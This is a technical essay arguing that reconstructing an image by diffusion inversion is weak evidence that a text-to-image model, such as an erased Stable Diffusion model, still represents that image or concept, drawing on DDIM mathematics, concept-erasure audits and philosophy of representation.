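# Why reconstructing an image through diffusion inversion is weak evidence that the model represents it

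## How a diffusion model makes an image, and how it is run backwards

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into an image, is a well-known example. Diffusion inversion runs this process in reverse. It takes a finished picture, such as a photograph, and computes a noise pattern from which the model should produce that same picture. Researchers built inversion for photo editing, but some have since used it to test what a model contains. When a model closely regenerates a picture from the computed noise, they conclude that the model still contains the picture, or the kind of thing the picture shows.

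### Noising and the denoiser

Write a picture as a long list of numbers and call it z_0. Training a diffusion model starts by spoiling such pictures with Gaussian noise, that is, independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 noising steps, each a little stronger than the last. Nobody has to carry out the steps one by one, because a single formula gives the result at any noise level t:

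z_t = √(ᾱ_t) · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a fresh array of standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is a number, fixed in advance, that sets how much of the picture remains. It starts close to 1 and falls to about 0.00004 under the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The picture is therefore multiplied by roughly 0.006 in the last mixture, z_T, which is practically pure noise.

The denoiser is the neural network at the centre of the system, written ε_θ(z_t, t), where θ stands for its trained weights. It receives the noisy mixture and the noise level, and it predicts the noise. Its training loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the prediction, averaged over training pictures, noise levels and draws of noise:

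L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture, since one can subtract the first from the mixture and rescale:

ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √(ᾱ_t)

At high noise levels this estimate is vague, which is why generation takes many steps. The loss constrains the network only on noisy versions of its training pictures. On other inputs, the network still returns a prediction, which may be good or bad.

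### Random and deterministic sampling

To make a new picture, the sampler draws z_T from a standard Gaussian and works down through the noise levels. In the original method of Ho and colleagues, each step removes some of the predicted noise and then adds a little random noise. Two runs from the same z_T can therefore end in very different pictures, so no starting point corresponds to a single picture.

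Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, took the added noise out. Their sampler, DDIM, uses the same trained denoiser without retraining and moves from one level to the next by

z_(t−1) = √(ᾱ_(t−1)) · ẑ_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)) · ε_θ(z_t, t)

(Song and colleagues write α_t for what is ᾱ_t here.) In words, each step estimates the clean picture and the noise, then mixes the two again in the proportions that suit a slightly lower noise level. Only the first draw, z_T, is random, so each z_T leads to exactly one picture. From here on, z_T is called the noise latent. DDIM was designed mainly for speed, and it reached a quality comparable to 1,000-step sampling in 20 to 100 steps. Its determinism also made it possible to look for the noise latent that produces a given picture.

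Song and colleagues pointed out that the DDIM step has the form of Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which repeatedly computes the current direction of travel and takes a short straight step. With an ideally trained denoiser, the ODE that DDIM solves is equivalent to the probability-flow ODE, a deterministic equation that carries noise to images while keeping the same distribution as the random process at every noise level. Such an equation can be solved in either direction, from noise to image for sampling or from image to noise for inversion.

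### The inversion step

Collecting terms makes the DDIM step easier to turn round. In the compact form given in *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025), it reads

z_(t−1) = a_t · z_t + b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t)

with two coefficients that depend only on the noise schedule: a_t = √(ᾱ_(t−1)/ᾱ_t) and b_t = √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)) − √(ᾱ_(t−1)(1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). Solving for the noisier array gives

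z_t = (z_(t−1) − b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t)) / a_t

This is exact, but it is not yet a recipe, because z_t stands on both sides. To compute it one needs the denoiser's prediction at z_t, and z_t is the thing one is trying to find. DDIM inversion gets round this by using the prediction at the point already in hand:

ε_θ(z_t, t) ≈ ε_θ(z_(t−1), t)

The whole procedure is then short.

1. Start from the picture, z_0.
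2. Give the denoiser the current array z_(t−1), labelled with the next noise level t, and take its noise prediction.
3. Put that prediction into the formula for z_t. Since b_t is negative, this adds predicted noise where sampling would have removed it.
4. Repeat until t = T, and keep the result as the noise latent.
5. To test it, run ordinary DDIM sampling from that latent and compare the output with the original picture.

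A made-up example with a single number illustrates the error. Let ᾱ_(t−1) be 0.9 and ᾱ_t be 0.8, so that a_t is about 1.061 and b_t about −0.158. Suppose z_t is 1 and the denoiser predicts noise of 0.5. Sampling then gives z_(t−1) ≈ 0.982. During inversion, the denoiser receives 0.982 instead of 1 and predicts, say, 0.48, so the inversion step returns about 0.997. An error of 0.02 in the predicted noise therefore produces an error of only about 0.003 in the recovered value. Finer steps reduce the error further, although the error from each step carries over to the next.

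The approximation is least accurate near the clean image. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2025), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found large errors in the first inversion steps even when they used 1,000 steps. A common remedy is fixed-point iteration, which feeds the estimate of z_t back into the right-hand side of the exact formula to get a new estimate, and repeats this a few times. The inversion method ReNoise works this way.

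Even the plain version reconstructs well if the steps are small. Song and colleagues took a model trained on the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and used it to encode and regenerate the test pictures, which were not in its training data. With 10 steps each way, the mean squared error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014. With no further training, the error fell to 0.0009 with 100 steps and 0.0001 with 1,000. These errors correspond to a PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel-level closeness in decibels, where higher is closer) of roughly 18.5, 30.5 and 40 dB. On larger pictures, of 256 × 256 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol got what they called reasonable reconstructions with 250 steps in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021).

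### What a system like Stable Diffusion adds

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A separately trained autoencoder compresses each picture into a smaller array, the autoencoder latent, and can decode such an array back into a picture. The diffusion process runs entirely on these latents, so z_0 in these systems is the autoencoder latent, and inverting a photograph begins with the encoder and ends with the decoder.

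A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The denoiser takes these in at every step through what Rombach and colleagues call cross-attention layers, which let each part of the image draw on each part of the text. With a prompt c, the denoiser's prediction becomes ε_θ(z_t, t, c).

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's pull. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without the condition, by dropping it at random during training, and at sampling time combined the two predictions:

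ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − w · ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty prompt and w for the guidance strength. At w = 0, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, which improves individual images but reduces variety. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) note in *There and Back Again* that larger values also increase the inversion error.

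### From photo editing to evidence about the model

Inversion lets people edit photographs with a text-to-image model. An editor can readily alter an image the model generated by keeping its noise latent, changing the prompt from "a cat on a sofa" to "a dog on a sofa", and sampling again. A photograph from a camera has no noise latent, so the editor has to compute one first. Adding random noise to the photograph does not guarantee that the model will return the original, as *MDP* (2023), a paper on text-guided editing, explains. DDIM inversion does better, but strong edits need strong guidance, and guidance spoils the reconstruction. *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) describes a widely used repair, null-text inversion, which adjusts the numerical encoding of the empty prompt at each step until the sampling path follows the inversion path. Editors judge these methods by whether they bring the photograph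 back, not by whether the model has learned anything about it.

That question arrived with concept erasure. Models trained on very large collections of pictures can produce nudity, copyrighted styles or private material, and retraining from scratch without the offending pictures is often too expensive. Concept erasure alters the finished model instead. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the task as removing an undesirable concept, given as a text description, from a pretrained text-to-image model, typically by further training. The simplest version, as set out in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), minimises

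‖ε_θ′(c_e) − ε_θ(c_n)‖²

where θ′ are the new weights, c_e is the prompt to erase and c_n is a neutral one such as "a photo". After this training, a request for the erased concept gets roughly the response that the old model gave to the neutral prompt. There is collateral damage: erasing "nudity" also degrades pictures of "woman" and "person".

The formula constrains what the model does when it receives a particular prompt. A model could satisfy it and still draw the concept when used in some other way, and a developer who has promised that the concept is gone would want to know. Auditors therefore look for other ways to get the model to draw the concept, and inversion is one that doesn't require a cleverly worded prompt.

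The leading example is *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024), which audited nine erasure methods, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The audit used six concepts: nudity, the style of Van Gogh, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and the tench, a fish. Not every method covered every concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues encoded each picture of an erased concept, inverted the result through the erased model with ReNoise, and then generated an image from the recovered noise latent. The inversion used 50 steps and the picture's caption as the prompt. Measured over whole sets of pictures, the reconstructions reached a PSNR of 25 dB or more, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range or less. Brushstrokes and brickwork came back less exactly than smooth skin and open sky, as one would expect of any lossy copying process. Rusanovsky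 and colleagues concluded that "the erased concept information persists in the model". They based this on the reconstructions and on a second measurement, of how probable the recovered latents are under the Gaussian from which sampling normally starts.

Inversion has since become a routine part of erasure testing. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, inverts a reference picture using either the erased model or a standard model of the same architecture. The erased model then samples from the resulting latent to test whether the concept re-emerges. *M-ErasureBench* includes this test on the grounds that the inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". That places the information in the latent, whereas Rusanovsky and colleagues place it in the model. The difference matters for an audit because, if the latent already carries the information needed to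 reconstruct a church, recovering the church is weak evidence of what the erased model has kept.

Rusanovsky and colleagues wanted a latent that was likely as well as one that closely reproduced the image. But their audit, like looser uses of inversion, is intuitively persuasive mainly because of a simpler inference, that if the model reconstructs an image, it represents that image.

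## What it could mean for a model to represent an image or a concept

Researchers use "represents" loosely when writing about image generators. When they conclude from a close reconstruction that a model represents something, they could mean any of at least five different claims. Some are true of almost any program that can output pictures, while others are hard to establish for any model. It also matters whether the claim is about one picture or a kind of picture.

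### One picture or a kind of picture

A particular image is one array of pixel values, plus any arrays close enough to pass for copies of it. A concept such as "church" covers a vast number of arrays that may have almost no pixels in common. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with cars. A developer who removes one memorised photograph of a car from a model still needs the model to draw cars, which it should no longer do if the developer erases the concept "car". The paper also distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where the model reliably generates a training image almost pixel for pixel, from template memorisation, where it closely copies only part of the image, such as the background.

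Audits of concept erasure test whether a model still represents a concept, but inversion works on one image at a time. Drawing a conclusion about the concept from an image therefore needs a separate argument.

### Five claims

For a fixed prompt, the deterministic sampler is a function G that turns a noise latent z into an image G(z). Let x be the image in question and C the set of all images that show the concept. The tester also has to choose how close to x an image must be to count as a copy.

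- Reachability: at least one noise latent z exists for which G(z) is close to x (or, for a concept, for which G(z) is in C).
- Generation: a latent drawn at random from the standard Gaussian gives a picture close to x, or a picture in C, with at least some stated probability p.
- Compression: someone who has the model can write x down in fewer bits than someone who doesn't. For a concept, the saving has to hold on average across the pictures in C.
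- Use: states inside the network carry information about what x shows, and the network draws on that information when it generates the picture.
- Training: the training data contained x, or contained pictures in C.

Whether the generation claim holds depends on the probability p and the prompt. Even an excellent model of churches will almost never reproduce a given church picture to the pixel, because it spreads its probability over so many others. For single pictures, the claim with a p of any ordinary size therefore holds only for those the model has memorised. For a concept, p can be something like one in ten. An erased model may hardly ever draw a church when the prompt is "church" but do so more often with another prompt.

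The compression claim comes from work on text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, write H(x) for the length of the shortest description of x, and H(x | θ) for the shortest length when the model θ is at hand. The information that the model holds about x is the saving:

I(x, θ) = H(x) − H(x | θ)

Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly. Morris and colleagues estimate it from the probability that the model assigns to x, because an efficient code spends about −log₂ p(x | θ) bits on x. They then separate memorisation from generalisation with the help of a reference model, θ_ref, which stands in for the true distribution of the data. What the tested model saves beyond the reference model counts as "unintended memorisation":

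H(x | θ_ref) − H(x | θ_ref, θ)

Suppose a training text contains the question "What is 2 to the power of 100?" and its answer. A model that can do arithmetic needs few bits to encode the answer even if it has retained nothing about that text, so the short encoding is due to generalisation.

Morris and colleagues turned to compression because people can get a language model to output almost any string with a contrived prompt, so the output alone doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Inversion raises the same difficulty because the noise latent is an input, and any complete description of the picture has to include it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the noise latent consists of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the autoencoder latent it replaces, so finding it does not by itself shorten the description.

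### Hard cases

A few test cases, two of them deliberately silly, help to separate the claims.

| Case | Reachability | Generation | Compression | Use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that outputs the pixel array for any index number | yes | no | no | no | no |
| An identity map, which returns its input | yes | no | no | no | no |
| A memorised training picture | yes | yes | yes | not necessarily | yes |
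| A plausible church that no one photographed | yes | churches yes, this picture no | yes | probably | churches yes, this picture no |
| A galaxy, in a model trained on dogs | in practice usually yes | no | little | no | no |

A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels takes 6,291,456 bits to store in the usual format. If we number all such pictures, a program of a few lines can turn any number into its picture. The program can therefore produce every photograph ever taken, at that size. But each number is itself 6,291,456 bits long, so the user has to supply the whole picture in another form, and a random number gives static.

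An identity map returns its input unchanged. If the input is a photograph of a church, the map's internal state contains all the information in the photograph at every step from input to output. So if carrying information were enough for representation, an identity map would represent every input it received.

Real models contain memorised pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 500 prompts that earlier researchers had linked to memorised training images. They generated ten pictures per prompt from random noise and compared them with the training image, using a network built to detect copies. At least one of the ten was a copy for 98% of the verbatim-memorised images and 0% of other training images. A short caption is therefore enough to reproduce a whole memorised picture, which satisfies both the generation and the compression claim. The 0% result also shows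 that a picture can be in the training data without the model generating it in this test.

It is less clear whether such a model uses a concept when it copies a picture. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) describes memorisation as usually tied to particular prompts and noise seeds. That looks more like retrieving an entry from a table than using a general concept of cars or churches.

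The church that no one photographed is the opposite case. It would be odd to deny that a model represents churches because this one is new, or to claim that the model remembers it. The galaxy is the most useful case for judging inversion, because it involves an ordinary diffusion model that lacks the concept. The model would probably still encode a galaxy in fewer bits than the raw pixels take, because it has learned general regularities such as smooth regions and continuous edges. Comparing it with a reference model that has learned the same regularities, but not galaxies, would cancel that saving.

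### Ability as the standard

Rusanovsky and colleagues use a definition close to the generation claim. They say a model has forgotten an image if it can no longer generate it "with a reasonable likelihood", and has forgotten a concept if it can no longer generate any image of that concept with a reasonable likelihood. They count an image as remembered whether the model was trained on it or generalised to it.

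There are good reasons to use this definition. Developers erase nudity because of what the model might produce, and the victim of a fake nude picture is no better off if the model composed it from other material. An outside auditor may also have no access to the training data. Morris and colleagues make a similar choice for language models. Their measure depends only on the finished model and the sample, since researchers often have nothing else. The words "reasonable likelihood" exclude the index program and the identity map, which would otherwise count as remembering everything. A promise that a concept is gone covers every possible input, and a single input that brings it back breaks that promise, so it makes sense for a security audit to look for the worst case.

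Rusanovsky and colleagues' test of this definition is harder to defend. They hypothesized that an erased model should have no high-likelihood noise latent that yields a high-quality picture of the erased concept. This is reachability with an extra condition on the latent, and meeting that condition doesn't mean the model has a reasonable probability of generating the picture. A latent can look like ordinary noise even though random sampling would practically never land near it, just as a lottery ticket with an ordinary number is still one among billions. They themselves noted that inversion might be "too powerful for this task", after an erased model partly regenerated a church picture that they had cut into patches and shuffled.

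The security argument is also weaker for inversion than for other attacks, because the auditor must already have the picture to compute the latent. Searches that turn up new pictures of the concept are more worrying. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) reports several such searches, and distinguishes between erasure that only steers the model away from a concept and erasure that makes the concept itself unlikely. UCE, one of the erasure methods tested, rewrites the layers that connect text to image. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 4.4% of UCE's pictures. After textual inversion, which despite its name searches for a text embedding rather than a noise latent, the figure rose to 71.2%, so by the standard of ability UCE had not removed the concept. For gradient ascent, which trains the model directly against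 the concept, the figure was 0.6% both times.

Other tests gave different results. Gradient ascent scored 61.7% when the model filled a hole in a picture of the erased concept, though much of that score probably came from the rest of the picture, since the classifier scored the whole image. A method called STEREO held up well against textual inversion, at 6.3%, but the concept returned in 21.2% of images when the erased model took over from the original model after 10 of 50 steps. Lu and colleagues treat such results as signs of residual knowledge. They may be, but the partly generated image came from a model that still had the concept, so it may already have contained some of the concept.

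### Representation as something the network uses

A model that can draw churches may or may not have anything inside it that stands for churches. When cognitive scientists explain behaviour by mental representations, they mean things that do stand for something. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes them as entities within a system that stand for others, often outside it. Machine-learning researchers often mean much less. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that they may call any internal state of a neural network a "representation". In that thin sense, a noise latent is trivially a representation of the picture, which may be part of why the inference from inversion sounds so natural. But the auditor computed the latent and fed it in, so it is not something the model learned.

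Harding, a philosopher writing about language models, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property.

To test whether a network's activity carries information about a property, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from that activity on many inputs. Many inputs are necessary because information is a relation between things that vary, and a single state is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. This is why the disagreement about whether the information needed to rebuild a church lies in the latent or in the erased model cannot be clearly resolved for a single picture. Rebuilding the church requires both a suitable latent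 and a suitable denoiser, and researchers can find out how much each contributes only by varying the pictures and the models.

The criterion of use requires an intervention. The researcher reduces the information about the property in the network's activity, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse. In an image generator, removing the information for "church" halfway through sampling should degrade the church but not the sky. Inverting a picture and sampling it again involves no such intervention.

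Misrepresentation is the least obvious of the three. Harding builds on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that incorrect representations help explain why a system fails. Her example is a language model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. An image model might similarly represent a blurred lighthouse as a church spire and add stained-glass windows. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of "carrying information", a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that representation cannot simply be information in that sense, since misrepresentation would then be impossible. A blurry reconstruction of a church is less close to the original than a sharp one, but the blur does not represent the church as something else.

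Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar account with four conditions. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman compares a map of Toronto used to find the way with the same map used to mop up milk. The map carries the same information in both cases, but only the navigator exploits it. Yetman also considers a rival explanation, a look-up table, which pairs stored inputs with stored outputs and doesn't require such states. Standard inversion cannot rule out such a table, because it checks one latent against one picture without changing anything.

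Shea ties representation to success, but Yetman requires only that the behaviour be robust. On Yetman's view, a person who consistently reads a map upside down and gets lost still has a map. By the same reasoning, an erased model that reliably steers away from churches may do so using an internal state that stands for "church". It would then represent the concept in the sense of use, even though it hardly ever generates it.

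Neither philosopher offers a strict definition. Yetman presents the four conditions as sufficient but doesn't claim that all are necessary, and Harding calls her criteria building blocks. Leaving these conditions and criteria untested doesn't show that a model lacks the concept.

### The argument, step by step

With these meanings in place, one can write out the inference from inversion in full:

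1. From some noise latent, the model generates a close copy of picture x.
2. A model that can do this represents x.
3. Picture x shows a church.
4. A model that represents a picture of a church represents the concept "church".
5. Therefore, the model represents the concept "church".

Lines 1 and 3 are observations that nobody needs to dispute. The problems are the inferences in line 2, from reconstructing the picture to representing it, and in line 4, from representing the picture to representing the concept.

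If "represents" means reachability, both lines of the argument are true by definition and the argument is sound. But the conclusion is then also true of the index program, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether erasure worked.

Under the generation claim, line 2 fails because finding one latent that reconstructs x does not show how often random latents produce images near x. Line 4 still holds. Close copies of x are also pictures of churches, so the model must generate churches at least as often as it generates close copies of x.

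Lines 2 and 4 both fail if "represent" means compress. Line 2 fails because the latent may need as many bits as the picture. Line 4 fails because a model that memorised one photograph of a church can save many bits on that photograph and none on other churches. Both lines also fail if "represent" means that the model uses what it represents. An identity map copies an image without using anything, and a network could retrieve a memorised photograph of a church without having any state that stands for churches.

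If "represents" means "was trained on", line 2 is false, because in 2020 Song and colleagues closely reconstructed test pictures that their model had never seen in training. Line 4 is trivially true, since a training set that includes a picture of a church includes an example of a church.

So the argument holds only if "represent" means reachability, the sense that makes its conclusion least interesting. Readers find it persuasive because they accept it in that sense and then take the conclusion to be about generation or use.

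### Reconstruction as evidence

An observation can fail to prove a claim and still support it. How strongly it does so depends on how much more often one would make the observation if the claim were true than if it were false. For a reconstruction, this likelihood ratio is

P(reconstruction | represents) / P(reconstruction | does not represent)

The odds one gives the claim after the test should equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. In an invented example, an auditor starts at even odds. If models with the concept reconstruct its pictures 98% of the time and models without it 95% of the time, the ratio is about 1.03, and a successful reconstruction raises the auditor's probability from 50% to about 51%. If models without the concept succeed only 5% of the time, the ratio is nearly 20, and an identical reconstruction would raise the probability to about 95%.

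The ratio also depends on which of the five claims we mean by "represents". If we mean reachability, a model that does not represent the picture cannot reconstruct it, so the denominator is zero and the test is perfect, but reachability holds for nearly every model. For the other four claims, the denominator can be large.

Kowalczuk and colleagues show how much the denominator can change within one method. They tested whether memorised images survived in models after existing pruning methods had removed the weights thought to be responsible. For each image, they adjusted a text embedding step by step until the model generated the image from fresh random noise. After 50 steps, they could reproduce 99% of the memorised images from models pruned with NeMo. With the same number of steps, they could reproduce at most 2% of images that the model had not memorised. That suggests a ratio of about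 50, which makes their conclusion that the images were still in the weights fairly convincing. With more than 500 steps, however, they could reliably reproduce arbitrary images as well, so both probabilities are close to 1 and success is almost no evidence of memorisation.

A ratio of this kind requires examples whose status is already known. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets up the problem clearly by treating memorised and non-memorised sampling runs as two competing hypotheses, each with its own distribution. It labels each run by how similar the final image is to its nearest training image, with 1 being a perfect match. Runs below 0.5 count as non-memorised and runs above 0.9 as memorised, and the method carries no guarantee for runs in between. Tests of inversion could limit their guarantees in the same way, since partly erased concepts are likely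 to be common.

A tester can also use the PSNR itself instead of only recording a pass or fail. If models with and without a concept both exceed the 25 dB pass mark, but models with it tend to score a few decibels higher, the exact score can still provide some evidence about whether a model has the concept. The tester then compares how probable that score is for a model with the concept and for one without it.

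For an erasure audit, the numerator can come from the unerased model, which certainly has the concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues did run the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 alongside the nine erasure methods. The denominator requires a null model, one known to lack the concept. None of their models could serve as one, because each was either the original or derived from it.

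## Why almost every image has a noise latent that reproduces it

A successful reconstruction is weaker evidence that a model represents a concept if models without the concept would often succeed too. We can work out much of how often they would succeed mathematically, without running an experiment. The deterministic sampler approximates a differential equation that pairs every image with exactly one noise latent, provided the denoiser's output changes smoothly with its input. This is a mild condition, which even a denoiser that is bad at removing noise can meet.

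### The probability-flow ODE

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, treated noising as a continuous process instead of a series of steps. (Their lead author, Yang Song, is not the Jiaming Song who led the work on DDIM.) In their equation for the random process, a function f describes the predictable part of the change and g(t) the strength of the added noise. In this notation, the probability-flow ODE is

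dz/dt = f(z, t) − ½ · g(t)² · ∇ log p_t(z)

Here p_t is the probability density of noisy images at time t. The gradient of log p_t, called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. We have no formula for the score of real photographs, but the denoiser estimates it as −ε_θ(z, t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t).

A change of variables makes the equation much simpler. Let y = z_t/√ᾱ_t be the rescaled picture and σ = √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) the ratio of noise to signal, which is 0 for a clean picture and large for near-pure noise. The result is the form that Song and colleagues gave in their DDIM paper:

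dy/dσ = ε_θ(z_t, t)

As σ rises, the rescaled image moves in the direction of the predicted noise. Inversion solves this equation from σ = 0 upwards, and sampling solves it in reverse.

### Why trajectories never merge

The relevant theorem is a standard one about differential equations, the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. It requires the denoiser to be Lipschitz, which means that some number L satisfies

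‖ε_θ(z, t) − ε_θ(z′, t)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

for all inputs z and z′ and all noise levels. In other words, a small change in the input never changes the output by more than L times as much. If this holds, and the output also varies continuously with the noise level, then exactly one solution of the equation passes through each point, and it extends all the way from clean picture to noise.

Any array of the right size can serve as the clean picture. A solution starts there and ends at some noise latent, and sampling from that latent follows the same solution back to the picture, so every picture has a latent. Two different latents can't lead to the same picture, because two solutions would then meet there, which the theorem rules out. The map from latents to pictures is therefore one-to-one and onto.

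The gap between two solutions can shrink no faster than in proportion to its size. If the gap is D at one end, it is at least D · e^(−LS) at the other, where S is the total change in σ. This bound may be tiny, but it is always positive.

This argument doesn't depend on the training data or the training loss. A neural network with finite weights and the usual kinds of layer is Lipschitz at least on any bounded range of inputs, even if it is untrained, and this is enough for the theorem as long as the solutions stay within such a range. Concept erasure changes the weights but not the kind of network, so the theorem still applies, and a picture of a church should have a noise latent in the erased model whether or not the erasure worked.

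People who work on generative models have known this from the start. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wrote that the probability-flow ODE can "encode any datapoint". *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) classes this ODE as a continuous normalizing flow, which is invertible by design. *The Blessing of Randomness* (2023), a paper on image editing, uses only the ODE's invertibility to show that there is a latent that ensures reconstruction.

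Training affects which latent a model assigns to a picture. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues pointed out that, with enough data and a large enough, well-trained model, the data distribution alone determines the latent for each picture. Two such models trained separately on the same data should therefore assign nearly the same latent to a picture of a church. A model trained on different data may assign a different one, but each model can reproduce the picture from its own latent.

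### A denoiser that always outputs zero

Suppose that a denoiser outputs an array of zeros whatever it receives. It is as smooth as a function can be, with L = 0, and it has learned nothing. The DDIM step loses its second term and becomes

z_(t−1) = a_t · z_t, with a_t = √(ᾱ_(t−1)/ᾱ_t)

Each sampling step multiplies the array by a number slightly above 1, and each inversion step divides by the same number. The usual approximation in DDIM inversion causes no error here, because the prediction is zero everywhere. Over the whole run, the factors combine to give

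z_T = √ᾱ_T · z_0

Sampling then divides by √ᾱ_T, which recovers a photograph of a church exactly, apart from rounding. This works with 1,000 steps or one.

For Stable Diffusion, the factor can be computed from the noise schedule. Over 1,000 steps, the variance of the noise added at each step, β, rises from 0.00085 to 0.012, with √β evenly spaced. Multiplying the values of 1 − β gives ᾱ_T ≈ 0.00466, so √ᾱ_T is about 0.068. If the numbers in the autoencoder latent have a typical size of 1, those in the noise latent have a typical size of 0.068. Ordinary Gaussian noise with 16,384 entries has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 128, while this latent has a length of about 9. An auditor who looked at the latent would immediately see that something was wrong, even though the reconstruction would get a perfect score.

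This model multiplies ordinary random noise by about 15 and outputs static, so the generation claim is false for every picture, even though the reachability claim is true for all of them.

The church would also come back exactly if the denoiser returned the same picture of a dog for every input instead of zeros. Sampling would add a fixed multiple of that picture at each step, and inversion would subtract the same multiple. A real untrained network's outputs are less regular, but the uniqueness theorem applies to such a network too.

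### A perfect denoiser and a point it would never generate

At the other extreme is a model that has learned its data perfectly. Let the data be single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. After mixing with noise, the numbers at level t are still Gaussian, with variance

V_t = ᾱ_t · s² + 1 − ᾱ_t

and the best possible noise prediction is

ε(z, t) = √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z / V_t

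Putting this into the probability-flow ODE gives a solution that one can write down directly:

z_t = z_0 · √V_t / s

A point therefore stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean at every noise level. At the final noise level, V_T is close to 1, so the noise latent is about z_0/s.

Suppose s is 0.5 and the value is 5, which lies ten standard deviations out. When ᾱ_t has fallen to 0.5, V_t is 0.625 and inversion has moved the value to about 7.9. It ends at about 10, and sampling from there follows the same path back to 5. The model reconstructs the value perfectly but would in practice never generate it, because a standard Gaussian draw lands ten or more standard deviations from the mean less than once in 10²² tries.

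In this model, the numerical error can't distinguish the outlier from typical data. At the noise levels of the earlier worked example, ᾱ = 0.9 and ᾱ = 0.8, one step of plain DDIM inversion followed by one step of sampling returns 0.981 times the starting value. Because the ideal denoiser is linear here, the factor is the same for a point one standard deviation out and for a point ten out. The percentage error depends on the step size and on s, but not on the starting point.

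The same formulas show what the Lipschitz condition excludes. If s shrinks to zero, the training data consist of one value repeated, and the ideal prediction becomes z/√(1 − ᾱ_t). Its slope grows without limit as the noise disappears, and every solution ends at the one training value. Something similar happens with any finite training set, since a denoiser that minimised the training loss exactly would send nearly every latent to one of the training pictures. Such a model would memorise its training set perfectly and fail to reconstruct new pictures. Real networks have finite slopes and only approximate this behaviour.

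### From the equation to a real sampler

The theorem concerns a continuous equation, while DDIM takes finite steps. A DDIM step is itself exactly invertible if

|b_t| · L / a_t < 1

because fixed-point iteration then shrinks any error by at least this factor each time, and settles on the only z_t that leads to the given z_(t−1). In the worked example, |b_t|/a_t is about 0.149, so any L below about 6.7 is enough. Smaller steps have a smaller b_t and tolerate a steeper denoiser. Hong, Lee and colleagues, in *On Exact Inversion of DPM-Solvers*, derived an equivalent condition and showed that strong guidance makes it harder to meet. Whether trained networks satisfy it at every step is an open question in practice, and Zeng and colleagues explicitly left aside the proof that a DDIM step is one-to-one.

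Plain DDIM inversion doesn't solve the exact formula. It takes Euler steps from the picture towards the noise, while DDIM takes Euler steps from the noise towards the picture, and these steps are not inverses of each other. Hong and colleagues observed that plain inversion exactly undoes a different sampler, one that uses the backward Euler method. If someone made a picture with a coarse sampler, using finer steps for the inversion alone will not recover its latent, because the inversion then approaches the continuous solution, from which the coarse sampler deviated. Hong and colleagues found that the reconstruction error stopped falling when they refined only the inversion.

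An auditor runs both the inversion and the reconstruction, and can reduce the error by using more steps in each. Song and colleagues tested basic DDIM inversion on CIFAR-10 images absent from the training data, and got a mean squared error of 0.0023 with 50 steps each way and 0.0004 with 200. The 50-step error corresponds to a PSNR of about 26 dB, which is within the range Rusanovsky and colleagues reported for erased concepts, also with 50 steps. The comparison is rough because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and Rusanovsky and colleagues used a different model and a better inversion method.

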